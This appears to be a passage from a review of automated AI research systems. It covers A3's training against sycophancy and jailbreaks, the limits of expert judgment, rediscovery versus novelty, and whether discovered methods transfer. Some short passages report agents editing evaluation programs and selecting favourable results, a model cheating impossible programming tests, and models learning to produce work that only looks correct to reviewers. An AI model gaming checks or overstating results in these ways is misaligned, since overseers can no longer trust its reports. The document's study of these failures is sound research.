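5. It trains the model on a mixture of harmful, harmless and ordinary messages, then adjusts the mixture and training settings over about 30 attempts.

The harmless messages keep the model from learning to refuse or disagree with everything. For example, a model that has learned not to be sycophantic should still accept a user's correction of a real mistake.

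A3 was tested on sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several tricks, mostly with a seven-billion-parameter model. The goal was a failure rate below 5% with little loss of general ability. On held-out sycophancy cases, the trained model failed 5.3% of the time and wrongly resisted the user in 1.1% of the harmless cases. Another approach to jailbreaks was to generate ten times as many messages as needed, without adjusting to the results, and train on the most harmful tenth. The resulting model failed in 12.7% of the test cases.

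The gains were smaller, though still large, on tests that A3 had not generated. The sycophancy rate on an existing benchmark fell from 68% to 42%, and the score on a political neutrality benchmark rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores on general tests hardly changed. The model that failed 42% of the existing sycophancy benchmark failed only about 5% of A3's hardest sycophancy cases. The tests differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that variations on a single example don't cover everything people mean by sycophancy.

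On a different model, A3 reduced sycophancy by only a little over two percentage points. The agent had to devote 85% of the training data to ordinary messages to keep the model from losing its general abilities.

### Looking for failures that nobody has listed

A3 can't start until someone has found a failure, but other methods look for problems that no one has specified in advance. One of them, judging answers without a rubric, revealed the losses in correctness and relevance that the rubrics had missed.

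Another method is to collect disagreements between judges and sort them afterwards. Mahmoud and colleagues gathered more than 53,000 cases in which the judge credited a criterion that the panel had rejected. They asked a language model to describe what went wrong in each case, then grouped the descriptions to identify the judges' typical mistakes.

Reading what agents did can also reveal unexpected behaviour. In the weak-to-strong study, the researchers caught several tricks that none of them had predicted. In early experiments with fewer restrictions, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra found that agents changed the evaluation program and selected favourable results.

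A3 produced many versions of a familiar failure, measured how often each occurred and reduced the rate. The broader methods found new types of failure but mostly left fixing them for later. Petri is in between, since people choose the scenarios but the auditor improvises. In the study of ten alignment failures, Petri sometimes ranked methods differently than the benchmarks did.

None of these studies gave open exploration and expert-seeded search the same model and budget and then counted what each found. The two approaches also depend on each other, because a newly found failure can become the next example for A3.

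### When the experts are wrong

Expert rubrics and lists of known failures depend on experts being able to recognise good work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, argue that experts sometimes can't do this in alignment research (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026).

Fuzzy tasks, unlike crisp ones such as proving a theorem, have no clear test, and experts may disagree on them. Some are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define one. The argument concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of honesty tests shows about how a much more capable model will behave in real use.

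If researchers train agents with human feedback on such tasks, the agents learn to produce work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. And they can produce far more research than people can review carefully.

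Researchers can draw a wrong conclusion from sound studies if they combine them badly. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and so are the people who review them.

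Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has often recovered from bad judgment. Most 19th-century physicists believed light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually changed their minds, but this took decades. An alignment error could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices.

Bowkis and colleagues base their argument mostly on reasoning, not experiment. They cite evidence that current models cheat and overstate their results. On impossible programming tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. But people caught those errors, so we can't use them to estimate how many go unnoticed. The results on rubrics provide some indirect support, because models learned to produce answers that a judge wrongly accepted. However, a stronger judge could still find many of the errors in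 those experiments, and Bowkis and colleagues are worried about cases where no stronger judge exists.

One reply is to work on failures that people can measure. The study of ten alignment failures made progress this way, using fairly easy checks such as whether a model agreed with a false statement. This avoids much of the problem for failures that people have already described well. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper on that study, cites Bowkis and colleagues in acknowledging that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also describes its benchmarks as only proxies for how a model would misbehave in real use, and it does not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

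Measuring a model against a list of known failures still requires difficult judgments about which failures belong on the list and whether good results on all of them mean that the model is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to study that kind of judgment on problems with known answers. Researchers could give agents finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data and check whether the agents reach the right conclusions. They could also use tasks that only specialists can judge, then measure which forms of help bring non-specialists closest to the specialists' answers.

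## How much of what these searches find was already known?

Testing agents on finished research works only if they had no prior access to the results. Claims of discovery face the same problem, because a search that returns a known result may have derived it independently, or its language model may have recalled it from training. A search can also produce something new by combining known parts in a way that nobody has tried.

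A rediscovery is good evidence that a search works if the search had no way to copy the result. Suppose an effective search would find a known method in half its runs, and an ineffective one in one run out of a thousand. Finding the method then multiplies the odds that the search is effective by 500. But if both searches use a language model trained on the paper that describes the method, both might return it nine times out of ten, and finding it is then not evidence that the search is effective.

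According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, François Charton and a handful of others first applied machine learning to mathematical problems that people had already solved, to see whether the techniques worked. This was a reasonable test for programs that had not been trained on mathematical writing, but it is a much weaker test of a language model, whose training data may include the solutions.

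### Machine learning from empty programs

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a search that had almost nothing to copy. It used no language model and started from empty programs, building machine-learning algorithms from 65 mathematical operations, such as adding numbers and multiplying matrices. The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by high school and left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

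Each program has three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer for one example, and Learn changes the memory after receiving the correct answer. The search repeats four steps.

1. It draws about ten programs at random from the population and copies the most accurate one.
2. It usually changes the copy at random, for example by inserting an instruction, deleting one or rewriting a whole part.
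3. It trains and tests the new program on small image tasks, such as telling two kinds of object apart.
4. It adds the new program to the population and removes the oldest one.

In a blog post about the project, Real and Liang (2020) describe the order in which techniques appeared. The first useful programs were linear models, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs, and their weights were fixed in the code. Later programs learned the weights by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts them after each example in the direction that reduces the error. The first version of this learning method was flawed, but the search soon fixed it and then improved both the prediction and the learning rule.

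The best program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, and rescaled each adjustment to a standard length. It also summed its weights over training, which has the same effect as averaging them. Real, Liang and colleagues match these techniques to published ones in an entry for a prize for human-competitive results. For example, the averaging resembles methods from 1992 and 2002, and the rescaling resembles methods from 2015 and 2016. The program classified 84.1% of test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a simple neural network and 77.7% for a standard linear method.

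The search ran 10,000 processes, each on its own processor core, and experiments typically lasted five days, equivalent to about 137 years on one core. According to the prize entry, a single experiment tested a trillion algorithms.

The project's best-known result, the rediscovery of backpropagation (the standard way to train neural networks), came from a separate experiment in which the researchers gave the search more help by designing its space around a known solution. They generated the data with small neural networks, so they knew that a solution existed. They allowed only the operations that such a network needs and fixed the length of each part of the program to match the known solution. When the search had a single network to imitate, it wrote that network's weights into the program. With many networks, the program had to learn the weights, and the search produced backpropagation.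 The researchers had left out derivatives, but the rediscovered program uses a step function, which is the derivative of the function these networks apply to their internal values.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which Real and colleagues changed the task and counted how often a technique appeared.

| Change to the task | Technique | Searches that found it with the change | Without the change |
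|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Noise added inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | Learning rate that falls during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten classes of image instead of two | Learning rate calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The first two techniques are well known, and they appeared mostly on tasks where researchers would expect them to help. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered known techniques, in its case standard corner sequences. The third technique is more interesting because the researchers don't know why it appeared. When a search keeps finding techniques we know are useful, we have some reason to take an unfamiliar one seriously. However, the searches that found these techniques started from a working neural network, and Real and Liang say the project had not yet evolved a fundamentally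 new algorithm.

The search space also ruled out some discoveries. Programs processed one example at a time, so the search couldn't find techniques that work on batches of examples. The programs also had no loops, so the search would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

### Answers that were already in the literature

Systems built on language models can return a known answer without anyone noticing. Paul Erdős left hundreds of mathematical problems, and a website tracks which of them are still open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. The solutions were in papers that had already been published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

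GPT-5's literature search was wrongly described as a series of proofs, but it was still useful because it found these papers, which the person who keeps the list had missed. Igor Pak, a mathematician interviewed by Quanta Magazine, calls ChatGPT "fantastic in finding the right references".

Later results are harder to explain as retrieval. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models. Mathematicians had picked questions unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

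Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to work on a question that had been open since 1983, which was whether Yurii Nesterov's method for finding the minimum of a function always converges on an answer. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs, but some of the steps were correct and useful. Ryu checked each attempt and put the correct parts into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later. Ryu had tried the problem before and knew the field, so he is less likely to have missed a published solution. But much of the credit belongs to him, because he decided which steps to keep.

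These cases show that language models can contribute to new results, but not how often they do. Terence Tao describes the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

Research ideas are harder to check than proofs. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate such ideas for novelty and feasibility. The experts concluded that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased existing work, with methods that matched one to one, or borrowed significantly from it, without acknowledging the sources.

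The experts' instructions probably matter a lot, because someone who isn't asked to look for an idea's source may call it new just because it is unfamiliar. The true share could be higher than 24%, because the experts may have missed some sources, or lower, because what counts as significant borrowing is a matter of judgment. With 50 documents, chance alone typically moves the figure by about six percentage points. To interpret the figure, we would also need to know how many human proposals fail the same test.

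Testing ideas by experiment doesn't show whether they are new. An evaluator that measures performance will reward a copied method that works well. Selection by score may even favour published methods, because they have usually passed some tests already.

### Where one system's ideas came from

The use of the literature is easier to trace in ASI-ARCH, described by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. It searches for language model designs that process long texts with less computation, which should grow only in proportion to the text's length. In the usual design, the transformer, the computation needed to compare words with one another grows with the square of the length.

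Before the search, the researchers condensed about 100 papers into a knowledge base of roughly 150 entries. After each experiment, a language model describes the weaknesses of the tested design, and the harness retrieves the three entries that best match them. The proposer then receives these entries and summaries of earlier experiments.

In 1,773 experiments, ASI-ARCH produced 105 designs that the researchers call state of the art. A language model then classified each component of every design as coming from the knowledge base, the system's analysis of its own experiments, or an original idea.

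| Designs | Knowledge base | Own analysis | Original ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,773 | 51.7% | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| Best 105 | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |
| All others | 51.9% | 37.7% | 10.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the best designs depend more on what the system learned from its own experiments. They see the low share of original ideas as desirable in such a specialised field. The best designs also used familiar components more often, especially gates, which control how much information passes through each path.

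These shares don't measure novelty. A component counts as "original" if the language model produced it without drawing on the knowledge base or the experiments, but it may have been described in the model's training data. The system's own analysis could also contain ideas from that data. Conversely, a design made entirely of published parts may be a combination that nobody has tried.

The design of the system also affects the result. The harness gives the proposer three entries from the literature each time, so it is unsurprising that about half the components come from the literature. The best designs descend from earlier successes, which would raise the share that comes from past experiments. Because related designs share components, the drop in original ideas from 10.4% to 6.6% is weaker evidence than 1,773 designs might suggest. The same kind of model also both proposes the ideas and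 classifies where they came from, and it may be bad at identifying its own sources.

ASI-ARCH discards any design whose training error falls more than 10% below that of DeltaNet, the human design it starts from, because such a result probably means that the model can see the words it is supposed to predict. The rule is a sensible guard against a known failure, but it would also discard a real improvement of that size.

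The improvements that remained were small. In the largest tests, the best design beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points, while Mamba2, a strong human design, beat it by 0.34. On six benchmarks not used in the search, the five finalists scored an average of 0.29 points above DeltaNet, and one scored slightly below it. With differences this small, some of the 105 designs may have been selected by chance.

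### Does an agent get beyond what it learned in training?

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent built to follow the scientific method, though Smith came to doubt that the method helped. The agent writes a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes code, tests it and explains any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stops, a second agent suggests a new way to look at the problem, inspired by an unrelated field such as architecture.

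The task was to write a program that finds motifs, short patterns in DNA where certain proteins bind. The resulting program, DALE, beat STREME, a standard tool, on 132 datasets. DALE's motifs ranked a real binding sequence above a shuffled one 84.2% of the time, compared with 80.3% for STREME's, and DALE ran 11 times faster.

DALE is mostly a new combination of known parts. It counts short DNA sequences and refines the promising ones with a standard statistical procedure, as earlier tools do. Smith says no existing motif tool selects its starting sequences the way DALE does or ranks motifs by two criteria at once. But ranking by several criteria is an old idea in optimisation.

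To find out what had produced this result, Smith tried ten versions of the agent, most with parts of the procedure removed. He ran each version ten times, and each run tested at least 15 programs. For comparison, he collected about 200 one-shot runs, in which a fresh agent wrote one program without seeing any earlier scores. He then estimated the expected best score from 15 such runs.

| How the programs were produced | Average best score after 15 programs | Best program on held-out data |
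|---|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Minimal prompt with the latest attempt | 0.890 | 0.874 |
| Independent one-shot runs | 0.846 (expected) | 0.876 |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the one-shot runs that used the prompt without the scientific procedure. The full procedure did worse than those runs and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The minimal prompt did best during the search, but its advantage disappeared on held-out data. Smith concludes that this kind of automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing", and that agents do not reason beyond what the model learned in training.

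The results support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. They suggest that repeated hypotheses and corrections added little on this task, which agrees with the good results Gideoni and colleagues got from independent sampling. But each one-shot run used about a million tokens, and the agent may have worked out part of its program during the run instead of recalling all of it. Finding that repeated attempts do no better than independent ones therefore doesn't show how much of each attempt came from memory.

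The study's best held-out result, 0.882, came from an evolutionary search, but Smith gives it little weight because repeated runs did not reproduce it. The agents could search the web, and they mostly looked up known motifs and standard algorithms, so some of the familiar material in their programs may have come from those searches rather than from training. The study covers only one task and one language model, GLM-4.7. A stronger model, or a problem with more informative feedback, might benefit more from a search loop.

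Even if Smith is right, recombination can still produce valuable results, as DALE shows. An untried combination can also be hard for people to find, because no one knows the whole literature.

### Ways to test whether a finding is new

A literature search can show that a result was already known, but it can't prove that the result is new. Earlier authors may have used different terms, or the result may follow easily from a more general theorem.

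Automated checks may also compare a finding with the wrong set of sources. ASI-ARCH compares each proposal with the five most similar ones from its own earlier experiments and uses a language model to judge whether the new one is a real innovation. This check prevents the search from repeating itself, but not from repeating published work. Gupta and Pruthi found that automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate even on ideas that a language model had deliberately copied.

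Researchers can also compare a result's publication date with the model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends. If the paper reporting the result came out after the cut-off, the model can't have seen that paper in training. But the result may have appeared earlier in a talk, a preprint or an online discussion, and an agent with web access can look up later work. Even if the training data excludes the result, it may include the ideas the result builds on. This check therefore helps to rule out recall, but it can't distinguish a new mechanism from a combination of known parts.

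Expert review can catch copied ideas that are worded differently. But the plagiarism study shows that much may depend on what the experts look for, and even specialists know only part of their field. Good reviews also take a lot of work. In *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) had outside reviewers read their system's reports, then inspected the code and tried to replicate the results. Of 19 claimed discoveries, six were at least minimally sound and incrementally new.

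The most direct test would be to remove a result from the training data, train a model on the rest and see whether a search finds the result. Training a large model for each test would be very expensive. A well-known result also leaves traces in textbooks, software and later papers. If researchers removed only the original paper, the model could reconstruct the result from those traces, but if they removed everything related to it, the model might lack the background needed to find it. AutoML-Zero avoids this problem because its programs start with no training data, but they also lack the knowledge that makes language models useful.

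An easier option is to change the problem so that the memorised answer is wrong. *CoEvo* (Guo, Zhang and Lin, 2024) used four equation-discovery problems that earlier researchers had adapted from a standard benchmark for this purpose. On one of them, which describes an oscillation, the best version of its language-model search had an error of about 10⁻¹⁰ on data outside the range it was fitted to, compared with about 0.01 for PySR, an evolutionary search without a language model. Reproducing the benchmark's original equation can't give such a result, but the model may still have memorised most of the terms in the altered equation, so this test can't rule out recombination either.

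These tests work better together. The case for discovery would be fairly strong if people published the result after the cut-off, experts couldn't trace it to earlier work, and the model couldn't produce it without a search. Matching the record is much weaker evidence, and AlphaEvolve did no more than match it on 36 of the 67 problems its users tried.

### Do expert seeds lead to more rediscovery?

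None of these studies ran the same search with and without a seed and then counted how many findings were already known, so we don't have direct evidence that seeding raises or lowers the rate of rediscovery.

Xu and colleagues came fairly close to testing this when they replaced their knowledge base with one compiled by GPT-5.5. After 120 results, the best score was 2.55 with the model's knowledge base and 2.52 with their own, and a repeat run with their own reached 2.43. Who compiled the knowledge seems to have made little difference to the score. But both searches were seeded with literature, and the comparison measured performance rather than how many of the ideas were already known.

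The CodeScientist results are weak evidence that experts can help a search produce new findings. Before the system ran its experiments, experts wrote two or three sentences about each selected idea, such as a suggestion for a better measure. Without these comments, the number of discoveries that were both sound and new fell by about two, from a total of only six. Jansen and colleagues counted soundness and novelty together, so the comments may only have made the experiments more reliable.

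A search can also stay close to published work when no expert has seeded it with an idea, as the automated researchers' searches did in the study of ten alignment failures.

Seeding a search with expert knowledge could raise or lower the share of its findings that were already known. A seed taken from published work will probably make the search reuse more of that work, but it also gives the system, and anyone checking its results, a record of what people have already done. Without that record, a search may rediscover just as much and present it as new. The kind of seed probably matters too, since an expert who knows the literature can use a hint to steer the search away from what has been published.

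## How far do discoveries carry beyond their first domain?

A finding can be new and still work only on the problem where the search found it. Whether a discovery transfers depends on which part of it people try to reuse. Suppose a team wants a better way to train image classifiers. An expert suggests a starting algorithm, called the seed, and an evolutionary harness spends a week improving it into a new training method. The method transfers if it also trains good speech recognisers. The harness transfers if it can find good solutions to a different problem, such as planning delivery routes. The seed transfers if it also helps other searches.

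A search harness, the methods it discovers and the skills a network learns can each generalize without the others. AlphaZero's training procedure worked for Go, chess and shogi, but the skill a network learned in one game did not carry over to the next. Even if a discovered method works in ten domains, the harness that found it may fail on a second problem. A harness may also succeed on ten problems by finding a different narrow method for each.

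### A learning rule found by machine

DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, is a large test of whether a discovered method transfers. A reinforcement-learning agent's update rule determines how its network changes after each batch of experience. People usually write this rule as equations, but *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in Nature, describes a search that found one. The discovered rule is itself a neural network, called the meta-network.

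1. The meta-network starts with random settings, so the first update rule is random too.
2. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn with this shared rule.
3. The system estimates how well the agents perform and calculates a meta-gradient, the direction in which to change the meta-network so that agents learn better from it.
4. It changes the meta-network and repeats the process.
5. The researchers freeze the finished rule and use it to train new agents in new environments.

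The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specified. With the finished rule, these predictions contained information about coming events, such as large rewards. The search was close to open exploration because people did not choose the rule, though they did choose its general form, the environments and the measure of success.

The first version of DiscoRL, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks that the search had not used, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both to the search, which produced Disco103. They tested the two rules on three more unseen environments: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing rules on several benchmarks, and that it also worked for agents much larger than those in the search.

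Disco103 did less well in an independent test with small agents. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained new agents on six tasks using Disco103, the well-known human-designed algorithm DQN, and a rule from Gaspard's own, much smaller search. The table shows the average score of five agents after 4 million steps (higher is better).

| Task | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
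| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four tasks and Disco103 on two, although the gap on Seaquest is small compared with the differences between agents. The last four tasks are Atari games that the search had used, so unfamiliar games can't explain why Disco103 trailed on Breakout and Space Invaders. But Gaspard's agents read the console's memory instead of the screen, had much smaller networks, and trained for far less time than those in DeepMind's Atari evaluation. A rule that transfers to new games can apparently still do poorly with a different kind of agent.

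### Why varied tests matter

A search can only select for transfer if its tests reveal which methods are narrow. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) gives a small example. Its search for a learning rule started from scratch, once with a single training environment (balancing a pole) and once with two (balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft). With two environments, the search rediscovered a standard formula, which tells the agent to minimise

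(Q(s, a) − [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)])²

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. The formula moves this estimate toward the reward r the agent just received plus its best estimate for the next situation, s′. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

With one environment, the search found the same formula without γ. Both searches reached the maximum score in training, so the scores did not show that the rules differed. Neither search started from a known algorithm, so the difference came from the second test. The paper suggests from this that a range of difficulty in training matters for finding rules that generalise, though it compares only two setups.

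An invented example shows why extra tests can help more than a seed. Suppose a search finds 1,000 narrow methods for every general one. A general method passes every test, while a narrow one has an independent 30% chance of passing each test. The table shows the probability that a method that has passed every test is general.

| | One test | Five tests | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seed | 0.3% | 29% | 99% |
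| A seed that makes the general method 50 times more common | 14% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Here, four more tests help more than the seed does, and the two work well together. But extra tests use up the evaluation budget, so the search can try fewer candidates. The calculation assumes that passing one test doesn't make a narrow method more likely to pass the next. If the tests were ten near copies of one game, they would rule out few narrow methods that a single game wouldn't.

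Gaspard's rule illustrates this problem. It came from 16 games in which neural networks with random settings determined each action's effect and reward. On four new games of the same kind, agents trained with the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the six tasks in the earlier table, they closed only 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. The generated games all had four actions, lasted exactly 128 steps and gave a reward at every step. The human-designed tasks vary much more. On Acrobot, for example, an agent must build up momentum before it can reach the goal. Gaspard's search was also short, at about 225 million steps compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57, so lack of variety may not be the only cause.

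The training environments don't have to resemble the target closely. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) found a learning rule using only toy environments, and it reached what they call non-trivial performance on Atari games. Oh and colleagues later found that DiscoRL improved as they increased the number, diversity and complexity of the environments. It also improved with more total experience, so variety may account for only part of the gain.

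DiscoGen supplies varied tests for systems that search for machine-learning algorithms; it is not part of the DiscoRL project. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that existing benchmarks generally evaluate an algorithm on the datasets the agent used to develop it. DiscoGen withholds a second group of datasets until the search is over, and the algorithms often did worse on these. The researchers also used DiscoGen to improve the prompts that guide a discovery agent. Prompts tuned on a wider range of tasks worked better, even in areas of machine learning left out of the tuning, though this shows that the prompts transferred, not the algorithms the agent found.

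### No harness wins everywhere

Developers often present a harness as a general tool after testing it a few times on a few problems. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested whether harnesses are that general. They ran 30 harnesses with four language models on three mathematical problems, which made 12 model-problem pairs, and used more than 3.1 million model outputs. Within each pair, every harness got the same number of outputs per run.

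The baseline was the simplest harness, which always prompted the model to improve the best program so far. The researchers then added features from two well-known systems, OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover, one at a time. These included a larger archive, occasional returns to weaker programs, separate populations, and the kind of tree search AlphaGo used.

Each harness ran five times on each pair, and its best result was compared with the best of five baseline runs, drawn repeatedly from a larger pool. The strongest harness builds on the best program 80% of the time and on a random earlier program the other 20%. It beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 pairs in 91% of the draws, versus 3% for the full OpenEvolve design.

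The strongest harness's result is weak evidence that it beats the baseline, because it was the best of about 30. If that harness were no better than the baseline, a result this good would have a probability of 0.023. But if none of the 30 were better and the tests were independent, at least one would still look this good about half the time. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the probability rose to 0.678.

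Some harnesses did help on particular pairs of model and problem. The Heilbronn triangle problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. With GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest harness averaged 0.92 on this problem, compared with the baseline's 0.83. The same harness and model averaged 0.938 on a problem about an autocorrelation inequality, slightly below the baseline's 0.942. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a harness for each model and problem, as one would any other setting.

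The results show that success on one problem is poor evidence that a harness will help on another. They don't prove that all harnesses are equally good, because five runs per pair can miss a modest advantage, all three problems are mathematical, and the largest model had 120 billion parameters.

### Why single runs mislead

The same harness can produce very different results from one run to the next. Gupta and colleagues ran the baseline 100 times on the Heilbronn triangle with Qwen3-4B, a small model. The average score was 0.32 and the best was 0.88. A developer who ran a new harness once and got 0.6 might think it had nearly doubled the baseline's average, even though the baseline sometimes scores above 0.6.

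Reporting the best of several runs doesn't solve the problem, because one high score can look like a breakthrough even when the harness is no better than the baseline on average. One of the harnesses reached 0.816 in its best of five runs on this pair, and the best of five baseline runs would score that high only about 5% of the time. But the harness's five runs averaged 0.30, slightly below the baseline's average.

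How much scores vary between runs depends on the model and the problem. On circle packing with GPT-OSS-20B, 30 baseline runs averaged 0.968 and the best reached 0.998, so a single run is more informative there than on the autocorrelation problem, where the same model's runs split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group. All nine final programs that adjusted the solution in large steps landed in the high group, while most of those with very small steps landed in the low one. Two developers could run the same software and reach opposite conclusions because one run happened to produce a program with larger steps.

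Early results can still help to choose a harness. On most pairs, the ranking of scores halfway through a run correlated strongly with the final ranking. Gupta and colleagues therefore simulated a strategy that starts 12 runs with different harnesses, keeps the best five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three quarters. This strategy uses the same budget as five full runs and scored 85.75% on average, compared with 84.35% for five baseline runs and 82.49% for five runs of one harness picked at random.

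This suggests that a way of choosing harnesses may transfer better than any single harness. However, nearly 90% of the gain over the baseline came from the Heilbronn triangle problem, and even on that problem the strategy did worse than the baseline with Qwen3-4B. The strategy also picks runs that score well early, so it could drop a slow-starting harness that would have won. The maze experiments with novelty search suggest the same risk.

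### What random search revealed about expert seeds

Neural architecture search is an older field that uses automated search to design neural networks. Experts define a search space of building blocks and ways to connect them, and a program looks for a good design within it. Researchers hoped that such programs would replace expert design.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared architecture search programs with random search, which draws designs at random and keeps the best. On two standard benchmarks, one for text and one for images, random search that stopped weak candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method. A version in which candidate designs shared trained weights did better still and set a new record on the text benchmark. Gupta and colleagues cite this study and one by Yang and colleagues as evidence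 that random search is a strong baseline for architecture search.

If random search does as well as a sophisticated program, the program's method of choosing candidates can't explain its success. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older network classifies 93.0% of images correctly, an average design from the search space 96.5%, the best design found by random search 97.1%, and the program's best design 97.2%. Of the total gain of 4.2 points, 3.5 come from the search space and the training procedure, 0.6 from testing many designs and keeping the best, and 0.1 from the program's method of choosing candidates. A published comparison that gave only the first and last figures would make the program look responsible for all 4.2 points.

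The experts had already excluded most bad designs, so their seed affected every candidate that random search could draw. Random search is therefore not the same as open exploration. Gideoni and colleagues later found a similar result with language models, where a better formulation of the Fourier inequality helped more than the choice of search method.

Experts can also seed the first designs instead of the search space. *A Survey on Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes searches that start from trivial networks, random ones or the best existing ones. Starting from the best existing networks produces good results early, but according to the survey, such a search can hardly evolve novel designs. In one study it covers, a search that started from trivial networks still produced a competitive one.

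Later work has tried to make the search space less restrictive. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) uses einspace, a search space that builds networks from basic operations. The search represents each design as a tree and changes it by replacing a randomly chosen branch with a new one. It can start from random designs or from a network already known to work well. The paper's example seeds are a convolutional network for images and a transformer for text, so the best starting design may depend on the task even when the search space and harness stay the same.

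Expert advice that helps one search method may not help another. In the circle-packing experiments, the expert prompt that helped ShinkaEvolve slightly lowered the scores of two simpler methods on the same problem. Broader guidance may transfer more widely, since training on rubrics from medical papers also improved research plans in other fields.

### Do seeded searches find methods that transfer better?

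The closest comparison so far gives mixed results. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of discovering parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the seeded version, a language model started from a known algorithm and proposed improvements in code. In another, an evolutionary search adjusted the weights of a neural network that did the same job as the code. Both searches used either a simulated walking robot or a set of four small arcade games, and the researchers then tested the discoveries in other environments.

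One task was to find a function that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. The language model started from PPO, a widely used algorithm. Its functions did significantly worse than the evolved networks on the training tasks, but performed best in new environments. This did not surprise Goldie and colleagues, because the functions stayed close to PPO, which they expected to work on many tasks.

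The results were similar for an optimiser with memory, where the language model started from Adam, a standard method. Its best version was very close to Adam and did better in new environments than the evolved optimiser, which had become too specialised. For a simpler optimiser, the language model did best on both the training tasks and the new ones. But when the optimiser had many unusual inputs and no memory, the language model failed badly on both, apparently because it couldn't find a way to use those inputs.

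Researchers had used PPO and Adam on many problems for years before these searches began. If that is why the seeded results transferred, starting from these algorithms partly substituted for testing on varied problems. It would also explain why a seed could improve transfer while making a new mechanism less likely, since a search that changes PPO very little will keep most of its strengths and find little that is new.

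However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because the seeded and evolved versions used different search methods and the evolved function that limits updates also started near PPO. The researchers tuned the known algorithms' settings in each environment, including those used to test transfer, which helped the seeded versions. They also ran each search only once. They couldn't try the seeded approach on another part of the algorithm because they could find no suitable starting point.

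The transfer tests of the automated researchers' methods and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents don't settle the question either, because none compared the findings of seeded and unseeded searches.

DiscoGen can vary the starting point and measure transfer in the same experiment. Its tasks begin with either a working baseline or an empty template, and the final test uses hidden datasets. Goldie and colleagues included both options because each has a drawback. Agents that start from complete code may do little more than adjust its settings, while an empty file can be too hard to start from. They also compare the two options, but a baseline program is only one kind of seed. None of these studies ran the same search with and without hints, rubrics or lists of known failures and then tested both sets of findings in a new domain.
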